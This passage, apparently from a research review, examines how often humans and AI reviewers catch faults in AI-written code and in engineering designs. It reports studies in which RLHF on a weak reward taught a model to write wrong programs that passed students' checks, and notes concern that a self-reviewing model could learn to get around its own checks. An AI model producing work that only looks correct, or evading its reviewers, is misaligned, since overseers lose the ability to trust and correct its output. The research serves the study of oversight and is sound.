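The evidence is mixed on whether *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking it, affects reviewers, though it is a common explanation. If people deferred to AI as such, they should accept more wrong revisions labelled as AI work than labelled as human work. Singh and colleagues found no supported difference, and the 37 students accepted machine-labelled changes less often. Of Rahman and colleagues' respondents, 64.9 percent reported lower initial trust in AI-written pull requests.

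The evidence of automation bias is better for people who write code with an AI's help. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which 47 participants did security-related programming tasks. Those who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. This matters for review because the person who submits an AI-written change is often supposed to be its first reviewer.

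Reviewers do seem to rely on how finished a piece of work looks, whoever or whatever produced it. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, asked 173 programmers to solve a JavaScript problem alone, then gave them an AI-written solution, with or without explanatory comments, and let them revise their own. The comments significantly affected how much of the AI's code people adopted, regardless of their expertise, even though comments have no effect on what a program does. Comments can help a reader understand code, so responding to them isn't necessarily a mistake, but an AI can write a clear comment above a wrong line as easily as above a correct one.

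Good style is another unreliable sign of correct code. In Tang and colleagues' study, 11 of the 28 participants praised the style and readability of Copilot's code, and some rated it above human code, although every routine they had checked was faulty. Some also thought that Copilot made mistakes in the logic, while people were more likely to get details wrong. A reviewer who treats tidy code as a sign of a careful author will be wrong more often if the author can produce tidy code without understanding the problem.

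A reviewer can also ask a human author why the code is written as it is. Practitioners in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* often complain that AI code arrives without a design rationale and that there is nobody to ask. The study proposes that this makes reviews slower, less effective and less motivating, but it bases this theory on what practitioners write and does not test it. A game developer in the eye-tracking study would assume that a human had a reason for writing strange code, but said that strangeness in AI code stood out immediately. This suspicion can help reviewers catch only the faults that look strange.

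High mental load makes all of this worse. A reviewer has to work out what the change does, remember what the rest of the system requires and think of inputs that might break it. When that becomes too much, the reviewer may be tempted to check something easier, such as whether the code resembles a correct solution or passes a couple of tests. One practitioner in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports being "more drained than I'd be after twice as long actually writing code". This is a single opinion, but Tang and colleagues also measured a higher workload in their informed group, which suggests that careful checking is tiring. Those participants did better on a few short tasks in a two-hour session, but they might not have kept it up through a full day of reviews.

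### Training on what reviewers check

A model's training can also make its faults harder to find, even if nobody intends this. Many developers train models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). They collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model so that its answers score highly. If raters can't always distinguish a correct answer from one that only looks correct, the training rewards both.

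Wen and colleagues tested this on programming with APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter model, small even in 2024, to imitate correct solutions. They had too few human ratings for the next step, so they built a substitute from how people judged programs. People typically wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63).

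Ten computer science and electronic engineering students then judged programs from before and after this training, without knowing which were which. They could run each program and write their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. The full set of APPS tests determined which programs were actually wrong.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
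| Miss rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| False alarm rate (derived) | about 38% | about 38% |
| Factor by which acceptance multiplies the odds of a fault (derived) | 0.47 | 0.77 |

The last two rows are calculated from the paper's other results. Training raised the share of programs that the students accepted by 14.3 points and their error rate by 14.4 points, while the share of correct programs barely changed. Nearly all the additional programs they accepted must therefore have been wrong. Since the miss rate rose by 18.3 points, about 14.35 / 18.3, or 78 percent, of the programs were wrong. Misses then account for about 23 of the 31.3 points of error before training, and false alarms on the 22 percent of programs that were correct must account for the remaining 8. That gives a false alarm rate of about 38 percent before training, and the same calculation gives a similar rate afterward.

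These derived figures are approximate because Wen and colleagues calculated the miss rates only on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, and counted "unsure" as a rejection, which raises the false alarm rate. But a student's acceptance clearly became weaker evidence that a program was correct. Before the training, it roughly halved the odds that the program was wrong, but afterwards it reduced them by only about a quarter.

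The students were no less careful with the programs written after the training. They spent slightly longer on them (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first test a student wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all of the student's three to five tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the student tried but only 26.8 percent of the APPS tests, while the untrained model's program failed at least one of the student's tests but passed 58.3 percent of the APPS tests.

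The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder to follow and led the students to rely more on testing. They contained fewer of the errors that people look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. The training therefore made both reading the code and simple testing less effective for the students.

A fair objection to the programming experiment is that its training used only two easy tests and no human approval. The paper's other experiment partly addresses this. Models answered questions about long texts, and one of the rewards came from human preferences collected by Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. The miss rate rose from 46.7 to 70.2 percent. But the judges had only three minutes per question, and the task tested reading comprehension rather than engineering.

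The programming result is also fragile. With ten judges, the rise in individual error rates barely reached statistical significance (*p* = 0.049). Nobody seems to have published a replication with professional developers or a current model.

In a further test, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for fully correct answers instead. It gave more correct answers, and its wrong ones misled people far less often, so the problem was the weak reward, not reinforcement learning in general. This matters for coding agents because developers train some of them on tasks whose tests let wrong patches through, as in SWE-Gym. A model that learns from such tests may become good at producing the faults they miss. It is not yet known whether human reviewers also miss those faults more often, but that probably depends on how closely their checks resemble the tests.

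### Laboratory reviewers and real ones

Unlike reviewers in a real project, participants in these experiments mostly did not know the code, could not ask colleagues and did not have the project's tests. Khojah and colleagues deliberately left out tests, Tang and colleagues blocked web searches, and Wen and colleagues' students had never seen the programs before. A SymPy maintainer might have recognised the fault in the patch about imaginary coordinates without looking anything up.

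This objection is a strong reason not to read the miss rates as estimates for a professional team, but it doesn't fully explain them. The APPS problems are self-contained, so the students needed no context about a larger system, and they could test the programs as they liked. OpenAI's contractors had several years' experience and as much time as many working reviewers would spend, but they still caught fewer faults than the models did. Missing knowledge was part of the reason, but McAleese and colleagues thought the small number of comments the contractors made mattered more.

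Some differences also made faults easier to catch in the experiments than at work. Participants knew that their only task was to judge the code, and in two of the experiments most or all of it was wrong. A reviewer at work has other things to do, mostly sees sound changes, and may stop expecting faults after a long run of them. Since other differences favour reviewers at work, it isn't clear whether they miss a larger or smaller share of faults than the participants did.

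Comparisons within an experiment are more likely to carry over to real teams, because both groups worked under the same restrictions. A shortage of time or context might explain why Wen and colleagues' students missed 30 percent of the wrong programs at first, but not why they missed 48 percent later under the same limits. A real team's results could still differ, for instance if its own tests are strict enough to catch faults that a reviewer's quick tests would miss.

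Evidence from real projects has the opposite weakness. The maintainers who judged AI patches in the March 2026 experiment knew their projects well, but the researchers used their verdicts as the standard, so there was no way to tell when the maintainers were wrong. Tran and colleagues counted many blocking comments on AI-generated changes, which suggests that reviewers catch a good deal, but the count doesn't include the faults they missed. To measure a realistic miss rate, researchers would have to give maintainers patches with known faults from their own projects. The patches that SWE-ABS rejected would be good candidates, once someone had removed the unfair rejections.

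## How often do hardware and structural checkers catch the faults?

None of the studies below measured how often professional engineers catch faults in AI-generated circuits or structural designs. The closest experiment is a set of university exams in which 24 students judged solutions that an AI had written with deliberate errors. The evidence on professionals comes from human-made designs. Surveys of chip projects count the faults that everyone missed, and research on structural checking, most of it more than 30 years old, relies heavily on simulation.

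The older research is still useful because it shows which faults a check tends to remove and which it tends to leave. In one simulation, designers who rechecked any result that looked unreasonable removed 87 percent of their calculation errors but only 30 percent of the wrong values they had taken from tables. AI models rarely make arithmetic errors, so this kind of check may work less well on their designs.

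### What first-silicon success measures

First-silicon success (chips that work on first manufacture) fell from 14.4 percent in the 2024 survey by Siemens EDA and Wilson Research Group to 5 percent in the 2026 survey. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The 2026 survey had 320 respondents working on custom chips. If all of them answered this question, the 5 percent represents 16 people, and the margin of error gives a range of roughly 3 to 8 percent.

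Comparisons with earlier years are less reliable. According to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026), the survey recruited from industry lists until 2022, and since 2024 it has used a sample provider that screens people for relevant experience. The newer samples seem to include more people responsible for whole systems, who may hear about more of the failures.

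These chips fail despite extensive checking. Verification takes about half of project time, and Clarke reports in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* that some parts of the industry employ five verification engineers for every design engineer. Late projects have also become more common, rising from about two thirds historically to 75 percent in the 2024 survey, according to Siemens EDA's Harry Foster in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*.

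Logic and functional errors were the most common type of flaw behind respins in 2024. Clarke notes, however, that their share was stable or falling, while problems with yield, reliability, safety and security were becoming more common. In 2026, logic and functional errors were still a major contributor to respins, alongside firmware, power, clocking and timing.

It would be a mistake to read the 5 percent as a catch rate. Suppose a project creates *N* serious faults, and the whole process, from reading the code to running it on prototype hardware, misses each one independently with probability *m*. (Here *m* applies to single faults, not whole designs.) The chance that no fault escapes is

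(1 − *m*)^*N* ≈ e^(−*Nm*)

A success rate of 5 percent then means that *Nm*, the average number of escaped faults per chip, is about 3.0. If each project started with 300 serious faults, engineers caught 99 percent of them, and 19 out of 20 projects still had to manufacture the chip again. The 2024 success rate corresponds to about 1.9 escaped faults. The increase since then could mean that checkers became worse, or that they were as good as before and chips contained 55 percent more faults.

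The survey also doesn't separate the faults that people catch from those that simulators and proof tools catch. And a fault can escape even when a reviewer was right to approve the block under review. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) points out that a block can be correct, and pass all its tests and proofs, in a product that still fails once hardware, firmware and real workloads are combined.

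In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8 percent of respondents use AI beyond pilot projects, but only 9 percent describe it as broadly integrated. The definition of AI includes older machine-learning methods. Writing testbenches and tests is one of the leading uses. If the same model writes both the circuit and its testbench, it may misread the specification the same way in both, and the testbench will miss the fault.

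### How researchers studied structural checks

Structural checking is easier to study because a check has a clear beginning and end. *Checking Models in Structural Design* (Stewart and Melchers, 1989) examines three forms: self-checking, in which designers review their own work; independent detailed checking, in which another engineer works through the design; and overview checking, in which an engineer looks at the finished design as a whole.

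The researchers studied self-checking using engineering undergraduates' reassessments of exam answers, and the other two kinds of checking using surveys of practising engineers. They then proposed equations for how a check's success depends on the size of the error, the time available and the checker's experience, and compared these with the survey results. They found that fairly simple equations could describe parts of each process, but called the data limited and the results preliminary.

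The difference in participants complicates any comparison of self-checking with independent checking. If the professionals found more errors than the students, this could be because they were checking someone else's work or because they were professionals.

### Errors that look reasonable

A later simulation, *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design* (Stewart, 1992), shows why the size of an error matters so much. It divided the design of a concrete beam into 11 steps, such as looking up a deflection limit, calculating the beam's depth, reading the amount of steel from a chart and choosing bars from a table. Each step had a chance of error. The error rate was 1.3 percent for a single arithmetical operation, measured on undergraduates, and 2 percent for reading the chart, measured on professional engineers.

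A computer then ran the design many times with random errors. Whenever a result fell outside reasonable limits, the simulated designer repeated the last step, then, if necessary, went back several steps and finally started again. A beam depth counted as reasonable if it was within 50 percent of the correct one.

| Type of step | Errors per design before rechecking | Errors per design after rechecking | Removed |
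|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.205 | 0.027 | 87% |
| Reading a chart | 0.018 | 0.002 | 88% |
| Looking up a value in a table | 0.050 | 0.035 | 30% |
| Choosing bars from a table | 0.012 | 0.012 | 1% |
| All steps | 0.285 | 0.076 | 73% |

Designers notice a slipped decimal point because it produces an absurd beam. Someone who misreads a table usually picks up a neighbouring value, so the beam is wrong but looks ordinary. Errors involving tables made up 22 percent of the total before rechecking and 62 percent afterwards.

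These percentages depend on limits that Stewart chose and described as highly subjective. The simulated designer also noticed every result outside those limits, whereas a tired engineer might miss some. The figures are therefore better evidence of which errors such a check is more likely to catch than of how many a real designer would catch.

Practising engineers do use checks of this kind. *Quick Methods for Finding Errors* (Structure magazine, 2014) draws ten quick checks from interviews with 35 structural engineers about how they judge whether results are reasonable. It also sorts errors into four categories, one of which is the idealisation of the real structure, meaning the assumptions an engineer makes to model it. The beam with wrongly assumed fixed ends belongs in this category. Its calculated bending moment was a third too low, so a check that accepts results within 50 percent either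 way would miss the error.

### What a second checker adds

de Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri (2014), in *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*, simulated the design of a beam in a Dutch office building, with and without a supervisor. The designer and the supervisor both compared the result with what they considered realistic and sent the work back if it fell outside those limits. After two rounds, the process continued even if the value was still wrong. The supervisor did not recalculate anything, so this was closer to an overview check than to an independent one.

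Without any check, 78 percent of the simulated designs had the correct amount of steel in the top of the beam. Self-checking raised this to 85 percent, and adding the supervisor raised it to 89 percent. Self-checking therefore corrected about a third of the wrong designs, and the supervisor corrected about a quarter of those that remained.

Supervision improved safety much more than that catch rate suggests. For an inexperienced designer, it cut the simulated probability of failure from 1.3 to 0.4 in a thousand when the beam was part of a frame, and from 5.4 to 1.1 in a thousand when it stood alone. The supervisor missed most of the small deviations but caught nearly all the beams with far too little steel, which were the ones likely to fail. A catch rate that counts every fault equally can therefore understate how much a check improves safety.

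An experienced designer did only slightly better than an inexperienced one, getting 92 percent of designs correct compared with 89 percent. De Haan and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the task. They also warn that their results are useful only relative to each other, because the underlying error probabilities are quite subjective. They took those probabilities from a method for operational tasks and halved them to fit design work.

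*Error control in member design* reports another simulation, of a rafter in a steel-framed building. Checks were most effective at efficiencies between 0.6 and 0.9, and two separate checks were often enough to virtually eliminate failures from human error. If efficiency means the share of errors that a check catches, two checks would leave 16 percent of errors at an efficiency of 0.6 and 1 percent at 0.9. This assumes that the second checker is as likely to catch an error the first one missed as any other error.

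### What collapses reveal about checking

Failure studies provide strong evidence that serious design errors get through. Stewart reviewed the statistics and attributed up to 75 percent of structural failures to human error, and between 10 and 60 percent to design errors. De Haan and colleagues mention two Dutch cases that involved human error, in which five balconies collapsed in Maastricht in 2003 and part of a stadium roof collapsed in Enschede in 2011. Stewart and Melchers believed that adequate checking could have prevented many such failures.

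A study of failures alone cannot measure how often checkers miss errors. If a structure collapses because of a design error, everyone who checked the design must have missed the error, so the miss rate in a sample of such collapses is always 100 percent. The sample excludes errors that checkers found and corrected, as well as errors in structures that still stand because their safety factors are large enough.

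CROSS, a confidential scheme that began in Britain, collects engineers' reports of structural safety concerns. These reports also can't show how often faults get past checks, because engineers choose what to report and nobody counts the checks that worked. But a report can show how a fault got past a check, which may help other checkers look in the right place.

### Students judging AI-written mechanics

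*Evaluating Student Concept Mastery through Critical Analysis of AI-Generated Engineering Mechanics Solutions* (Rape, 2026) describes the only experiment here in which people judged AI-written work. In each of two exams, 24 students in a strength of materials course solved two problems and looked for errors in AI-written solutions to two others. For half the class, the problems to solve and the problems to check were swapped. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, wrote the solutions in February 2026, with instructions such as to be 85 percent correct but include several errors.

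The students did not know how wrong a solution was. They earned marks for identifying errors, explaining them and giving the correct approach. They averaged 21.2 out of 25 on these questions, compared with 19.1 on the problems they solved themselves. Rape suggests that the format helps weaker students, who may be unable to start a problem but can still comment on someone else's solution.

Students did worse at judging than at solving on only one of the eight problems, which concerned a metal bar with a hole and notches. The stress at the edge of the hole is much higher than the average across the bar, but Claude gave the average, 3.56 thousand pounds per square inch, as the maximum. One student earned full marks by pointing out the missing multiplier and reading its value, 2.45, from a chart. The half of the class that judged this solution averaged 18.0, with a median of 15, while the half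 that solved the problem averaged 21.3. Rape had requested the usual mixture of errors but judged that this solution had a fundamental flaw.

The lowest average, 17.7, was for a rigid beam that turns about a pin and hangs from two rods. Equilibrium alone cannot determine the forces in the rods, so the solution also needs a condition that relates how far each one stretches, which Claude left out. One of the student answers that Rape presents as representative correctly objects to the formula for the rods' cross-section. But it never mentions the missing condition, which is the central fault, and it wrongly criticizes the solution for ignoring the beam's weight, which the problem doesn't include. It still earned 9 of the 12 available marks, so the marks can't be read as catch rates.

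The list of errors that Claude supplied with this solution is also flawed. Claude first lists a moment equation as having the wrong signs, but its correction reverses every sign, so the two equations are equivalent. It then states that the wrong cross-section makes the stresses 1.27 times too large, when it makes them too small by that factor. It also states that the rods must stretch equally, although its own equation places one rod four times as far from the pin as the other, so that rod must stretch four times as much. Finally, the list omits a real error, which is that the equation for vertical forces ignores the force at the pin.

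If *P* is the load on the beam, the correct forces for the distances in Claude's equation are 8*P*/17 in the far rod and 2*P*/17 in the near rod. Claude gave *P*/3 for the far rod and 2*P*/3 for the near rod, so it assigned the larger force to the wrong rod.

In another example, Claude was supposed to include one minor error in the design of a cotter pin, which holds two rods together. The only error it listed was that it had not confirmed what a 40 mm dimension in the figure referred to. If it read the figure correctly, the solution may have contained no fault. The instructor evaluated the solutions and graded every answer, so the marks did not necessarily follow Claude's lists of errors. But anyone who asks a model to plant errors also has to check for unknown ones, or the study will count some correct objections as false alarms.

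Students are an imperfect stand-in for professionals. They have less experience and may not recognise an unrealistic result. But these students had just studied the topics, had ten days' notice of the format and knew their task was to look for errors. Each solution also fitted on a page or two, whereas a professional checker has to stay alert through hundreds of pages that are mostly right.

Students seem to be much less careful when nobody has asked them to look for errors. Monroe, Scheideler and Diamond (2026), in *Scaffolding the Transition from Student to Engineer*, followed about 120 final-year students at Dartmouth College who used AI in design projects. Early in the term, the students treated the AI's output like a textbook. One team's project plan included safety tasks that were physically impossible on its budget. Several teams reported that the AI had invented technical standards,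 and instructors had to return several draft reports that contained unverified content, including made-up references.

An invented standard is one of the easiest faults to find, because a quick search will show that it doesn't exist, but it still gets through when nobody checks. The instructors found no further unverified AI content in the final reports. This suggests that returning the drafts had some effect, although there was no control group and the students may have become better at hiding such content.

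### Do these findings apply to AI designs?

The effect of error size probably carries over to AI-generated designs. A check for unreasonable results depends only on the design, so a beam ten times the proper depth will stand out whether a person or a model designed it. Smaller errors should be as hard to notice as they are in human designs. For example, the reinforcing bar that GPT-6 Astra miscalculated for the bridge abutment was only 9 percent too short.

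The overall catch rates probably don't carry over to AI-generated designs, because people and models make different mistakes. In Stewart's simulation, calculation errors made up 72 percent of all errors before rechecking. For the three AI models in the ENGDESIGN study, they made up only 6 to 9 percent, and most of the rest were gaps in knowledge, broken constraints and misapplied textbook solutions.

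Suppose that 7 percent of an AI's errors are in calculation and that rechecking catches 87 percent of them, as in Stewart's simulation. If it catches only 30 percent of the rest, the same rate as for wrong values from a table, it would catch roughly 34 percent of all the AI's errors, compared with 73 percent of the human designer's. The 30 percent rate for the rest is a guess. It could be too low, because some broken constraints are obvious to anyone who compares the design with its brief, or too high, because a wrong assumption about a support may be harder to notice than a misread table.

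Adding a second checker may also help less than it does in the simulations. If two independent checkers each catch 75 percent of the faults, about 6 percent get past both. But suppose 20 percent of the faults are invisible to both checkers, perhaps because they work from the same drawing and it doesn't show how the beam joins its columns. If each checker independently catches 94 percent of the remaining faults, each still catches 75 percent overall, but about 20 percent of all faults get past both. The second checker then catches only a fifth of the faults that the first missed.

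## Can AI reviewers catch what people miss?

AI reviewers catch many faults that people miss. In a large test from October 2026, the best one pointed out 64 percent of the bugs that had entered software projects and were discovered only later. AI reviewers are much less reliable at deciding whether to accept a change. When three models each reviewed the same 90 AI-written patches, they accepted at least 45 percent of the wrong ones at every setting, and in more than a third of those cases the review had described the fault.

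### What an AI reviewer sees and does

An AI reviewer is a language model inside a program that gives it the code change and carries out the model's commands. The simplest version receives only the added and removed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. This is fast, but the model can't check how the change affects the rest of the system. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI runs on all its own pull requests. They found that GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms once it could read the whole repository and run code.

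An AI reviewer can report its findings as comments on lines of the pull request, as a colleague would, and leave the decision to a person. Or it can return a single "pass" or "fail" that decides whether the change goes ahead.

AI reviewers rarely run code, even when they can. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, recorded what ten models did during reviews. The models spent 75 percent of their steps reading and searching, and 8 percent running code. Running code sometimes helped. In one review, Claude Opus 5 installed the tools needed to build a program and showed that a required library file was missing from the result.

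### CRBugBench: bugs that people eventually found

Many earlier benchmarks scored AI reviewers on whether they wrote the same comments as a human reviewer, which penalises them for finding something the human overlooked. Yang and colleagues instead built CRBugBench from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed. It has 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source repositories and 800 from two large private repositories at one company.

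Human reviewers pointed out half of the open-source bugs before the changes were merged. The other half surfaced afterwards, so the researchers had to identify the change that introduced each one. They took the lines that the eventual fix altered, found the earlier commits that had last touched those lines, and chose the pull request responsible for most of them. This method can pick a change that didn't cause the bug, such as one that only reorganised the code, so they used a language model to check whether the lines had introduced the bug and discarded over a third of the matches. The researchers then read 40 of the final bugs, drawn from both halves, and judged 37 to be valid.

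For each task, the AI reviewer received the repository as it stood before the change, the change itself, and the author's title and description. It had no internet access, and nobody told it there was a bug. It ranked its findings by severity, and three other models then voted on whether any of the top five matched the known bug.

| Model | Caught, bugs found before merging | Caught, bugs found after merging | Average | Average, top finding only | Findings per review |
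|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | 42% | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | 39% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | 37% | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | 36% | 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.0% | 23.0% | 33.0% | 25% | 2.9 |

The catch rate rose from 47.7 percent with Opus 4.6 to 71.9 percent with Opus 5, which is only five months newer. Much of the rise comes from longer reviews. If only the top finding in each review counts, the rate rose from 36 to 42 percent. Length explains only part of the rise, though, since Haiku 4.5 wrote more findings than Opus 4.6 but caught fewer bugs. When Opus 4.8 was asked to be more comprehensive, it wrote 4.7 findings per review instead of 2.8, but its catch rate rose only to 64 percent.

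The benchmark can't show whether the extra findings were worth reading. Every change in it contains a known bug, and the researchers did not check findings that didn't match that bug. Opus 5 reported about five such findings for each known bug. These could be real faults, trivial points or mistakes, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

All the models did worse on bugs that people had found only after merging. This is expected, because somebody had already spotted the other bugs by reading the change. Catching 64 percent of the harder bugs is still impressive for a review that cost about three dollars and took eleven minutes.

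Yang and colleagues estimate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1 percent of the bugs, but nobody tested such a team. The first half of the benchmark consists of bugs that people caught, and the second half of bugs they missed. Opus 5 caught 64.2 percent of the second half, and averaging that with 100 percent for the first half gives 82.1. The real share is probably lower, because the benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody ever noticed.

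### Where the reviewers failed

Catch rates dropped by up to 25.5 percentage points on the private repositories. Only 22.8 percent of the bugs there were visible in the change itself, compared with 46.1 percent in the open-source tasks. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project or how the program behaves when it runs. But this difference explained only a fifth of the gap. Part of the remaining gap may exist because the models had seen the open-source projects in training, perhaps including the later fixes. Removing those fixes from the repository would not remove what a model had already learned from them.

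Across six leading models, 95.6 percent of reviews opened the file with the bug and 80.2 percent reported something about that file, but only 56.2 percent identified the bug. In some reviews, the models relied too much on what the code's author had written. In a task from Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what it was supposed to do. In another task, Opus 5 judged the rest of the file against the faulty line.

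Larger changes were harder for the models to review, as they are for people. After adjustment for size and other characteristics, the models' odds of catching a new bug were about half as high in bug fixes as in changes that added a feature. Yang and colleagues suggest that the reviewer focuses on whether the fix works and gives less attention to what else it might break.

### Ninety patches that needed a verdict

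Shen and colleagues tested AI reviewers as gates by having three Claude 5.5 models pass or fail the 90 Django patches described earlier. After the labels were rechecked, 55 of the patches were classed as wrong and 35 as correct. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before answering. The reviewers had the bug report and the repository, and could write and run their own tests, but had no internet access. They were told to fail a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

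The table's column for described faults adds together two groups from the study's results, reviews that rejected a patch because of the fault and reviews that mentioned the fault but accepted the patch.

| Model and effort | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Fault described, whatever the verdict (derived) | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, low | 67% | 6% | 42% | 4.4 cents |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 47% | 6% | 60% | 9.5 cents |
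| Opus 5.5, high | 45% | 6% | 65% | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, low | 65% | 6% | 45% | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, medium | 60% | 9% | 49% | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet 5.5, high | 49% | 9% | 62% | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, low | 78% | 6% | 38% | 0.2 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, medium | 64% | 20% | 45% | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku 5.5, high | 51% | 11% | 60% | 0.8 cents |

More effort helped every model, but Opus gained almost nothing after medium. Acceptance by Opus at its best setting roughly halved the odds that a patch was wrong, while acceptance by Haiku at medium reduced them by only a fifth. At low effort, Opus skipped its reasoning step on 18 patches and accepted all of them, including 6 that were wrong.

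In 111 of the 290 cases where the reviewers accepted a wrong patch, their feedback described the fault that the stricter tests had exposed. They may have judged that the bug report didn't require the behaviour in question. That would often be defensible, since the labels are disputed. At medium or high effort, Opus accepted only one of the six patches that clearly breached the bug report. A team that uses such a gate should still have someone read the feedback on accepted patches, because at high effort it described the fault in 14 of Opus's 25 misses.

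Knowing the official fix did not seem to help Opus 5.5 reject wrong patches. Given only the bug reports, it reproduced 67 percent of the official fixes' lines that it could not have copied from the reports, so it had evidently seen many of the fixes in training. At high effort, it accepted 57 percent of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it could recall completely and 31 percent for issues whose fix it could recall partly. It may accept wrong patches because they resemble the fix it remembers, or the issues whose fixes it recalls completely may be harder.

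Two of the three researchers have a commercial interest. Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that runs an AI review before every push of new code, and Zhang is a member of the project. But the main result doesn't make such a product look good, and the researchers registered the Opus hypotheses before running the reviews. A bigger concern is that Claude models, including the one under test, judged which reviews had described the fault, and no human checked those judgements.

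### Why the two studies give such different impressions

Much of the difference between the 72 percent catch rate and the 45 percent miss rate comes from what counts as a catch. In CRBugBench, the reviewer only has to mention the bug among the top five findings, while in the Django experiment it has to reject the patch. If describing the fault were enough, Opus 5.5 at high effort would have caught 65 percent of the wrong patches, close to Opus 5's 64 percent on bugs found after merging.

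The faults also came from different sources. People had noticed every bug in CRBugBench, and half were apparent to someone reading the change. The project's own tests had missed the errors in the faulty Django patches, and a model had to reject these patches without rejecting the 35 sound ones. The Django patches were also all bug fixes, a kind of change that gave the reviewers in CRBugBench particular trouble.

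Finally, Opus 5's CRBugBench reviews cost an average of $2.97 each, while Opus 5.5's patch reviews cost 12 cents each at high effort. Some of that difference comes from CRBugBench's larger changes and repositories, so it is unclear how much a larger budget would have helped on the patches. Opus 5.5 improved only slightly from medium to high effort, which suggests that it might not have helped much.

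The Django experiment is the better guide for a team choosing a tool to act as a gate, and CRBugBench is the better guide for choosing a reviewer that leaves comments. Neither measures how many bugs a person would fix after reading those comments.

### The cost of crying wolf

A reviewer can easily catch more faults by reporting every suspicion, but developers soon stop reading. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately gave up some catches to make the remaining comments more trustworthy. They want each comment to be worth more than the trouble it causes. Let *p* be the probability that a comment is correct, *S* the cost it saves if it is, *V* the cost of checking it, and *F* the further cost of a false alarm. The expected benefit is

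*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*

which is positive when *p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

Suppose checking a comment takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes the equivalent of another 10 in time and trust. A comment about a fault that would waste an hour is worth making if it has at least a 21 percent chance of being right. If the fault would waste only 10 minutes, the comment needs a 75 percent chance. A reviewer tuned this way will leave out many possible faults, so a review without comments doesn't mean it found none. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee.

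When OpenAI used its AI code reviewer internally, developers changed their code in response to 52.7 percent of its comments. This shows that they took many of the comments seriously, but it doesn't prove that the comments were correct. OpenAI also sells the reviewer, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

Open-source projects have been less receptive. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects up to November 2025. Projects adopted 16.6 percent of the code changes suggested by AI reviewers and 56.5 percent of those suggested by people. At least 85 percent of the conversations started by an AI reviewer ended after its first comment. Developers may have found these comments wrong or trivial, or may never have read them. The AI reviewers came from many different products, and newer ones may do better.

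### When the author and the reviewer are the same model

A model that misreads a requirement when writing code may well misread it again when reviewing that code. Zhong and colleagues found only 928 conversations in which an AI agent reviewed an agent's code, but in 94 percent of them the agent was reviewing its own work. OpenAI's code generator and code reviewer also use the same underlying model.

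OpenAI has some evidence that AI reviewers are worse at finding issues in AI-written code. Trębacz and colleagues took issues that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, and checked how many GPT-5.1-Codex could find again. It found a larger share in human-written code than in code written by Codex at every reasoning budget, and the gap was wider at smaller budgets. Authors also acted on 46 percent of the comments on pull requests written entirely by Codex, compared with 53 percent for human-written ones.

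Shared blind spots would explain these differences, but so would subtler faults. Codex can test its code before submitting it, which removes the obvious mistakes, and the rest would be harder for any reviewer to catch. Separating the two explanations would require at least two models that each review their own code and the other's. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code so far, but they are still watching for signs that the model learns to get around its own checks.

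Using a different model as the reviewer may help less than expected, because models tend to miss the same faults. In the Django experiment, Opus at medium effort missed 26 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort missed 28. If their misses were unrelated, both would have missed about 13 of the same patches, but they shared 21. Both models come from one company, but the pattern was similar in CRBugBench, which included models from two. Merging three independent reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol raised its average catch rate from 57 to 61 percent, and merging reviews by three different models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, raised it to 60. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, also found no significant benefit from showing a reviewer another model family's findings, though with only eight test cases the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

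A reviewer can also pick up the author's mistake from the comments and description that come with the code, as in the Selenium task. An AI agent often writes those too.

### What people do with an AI review

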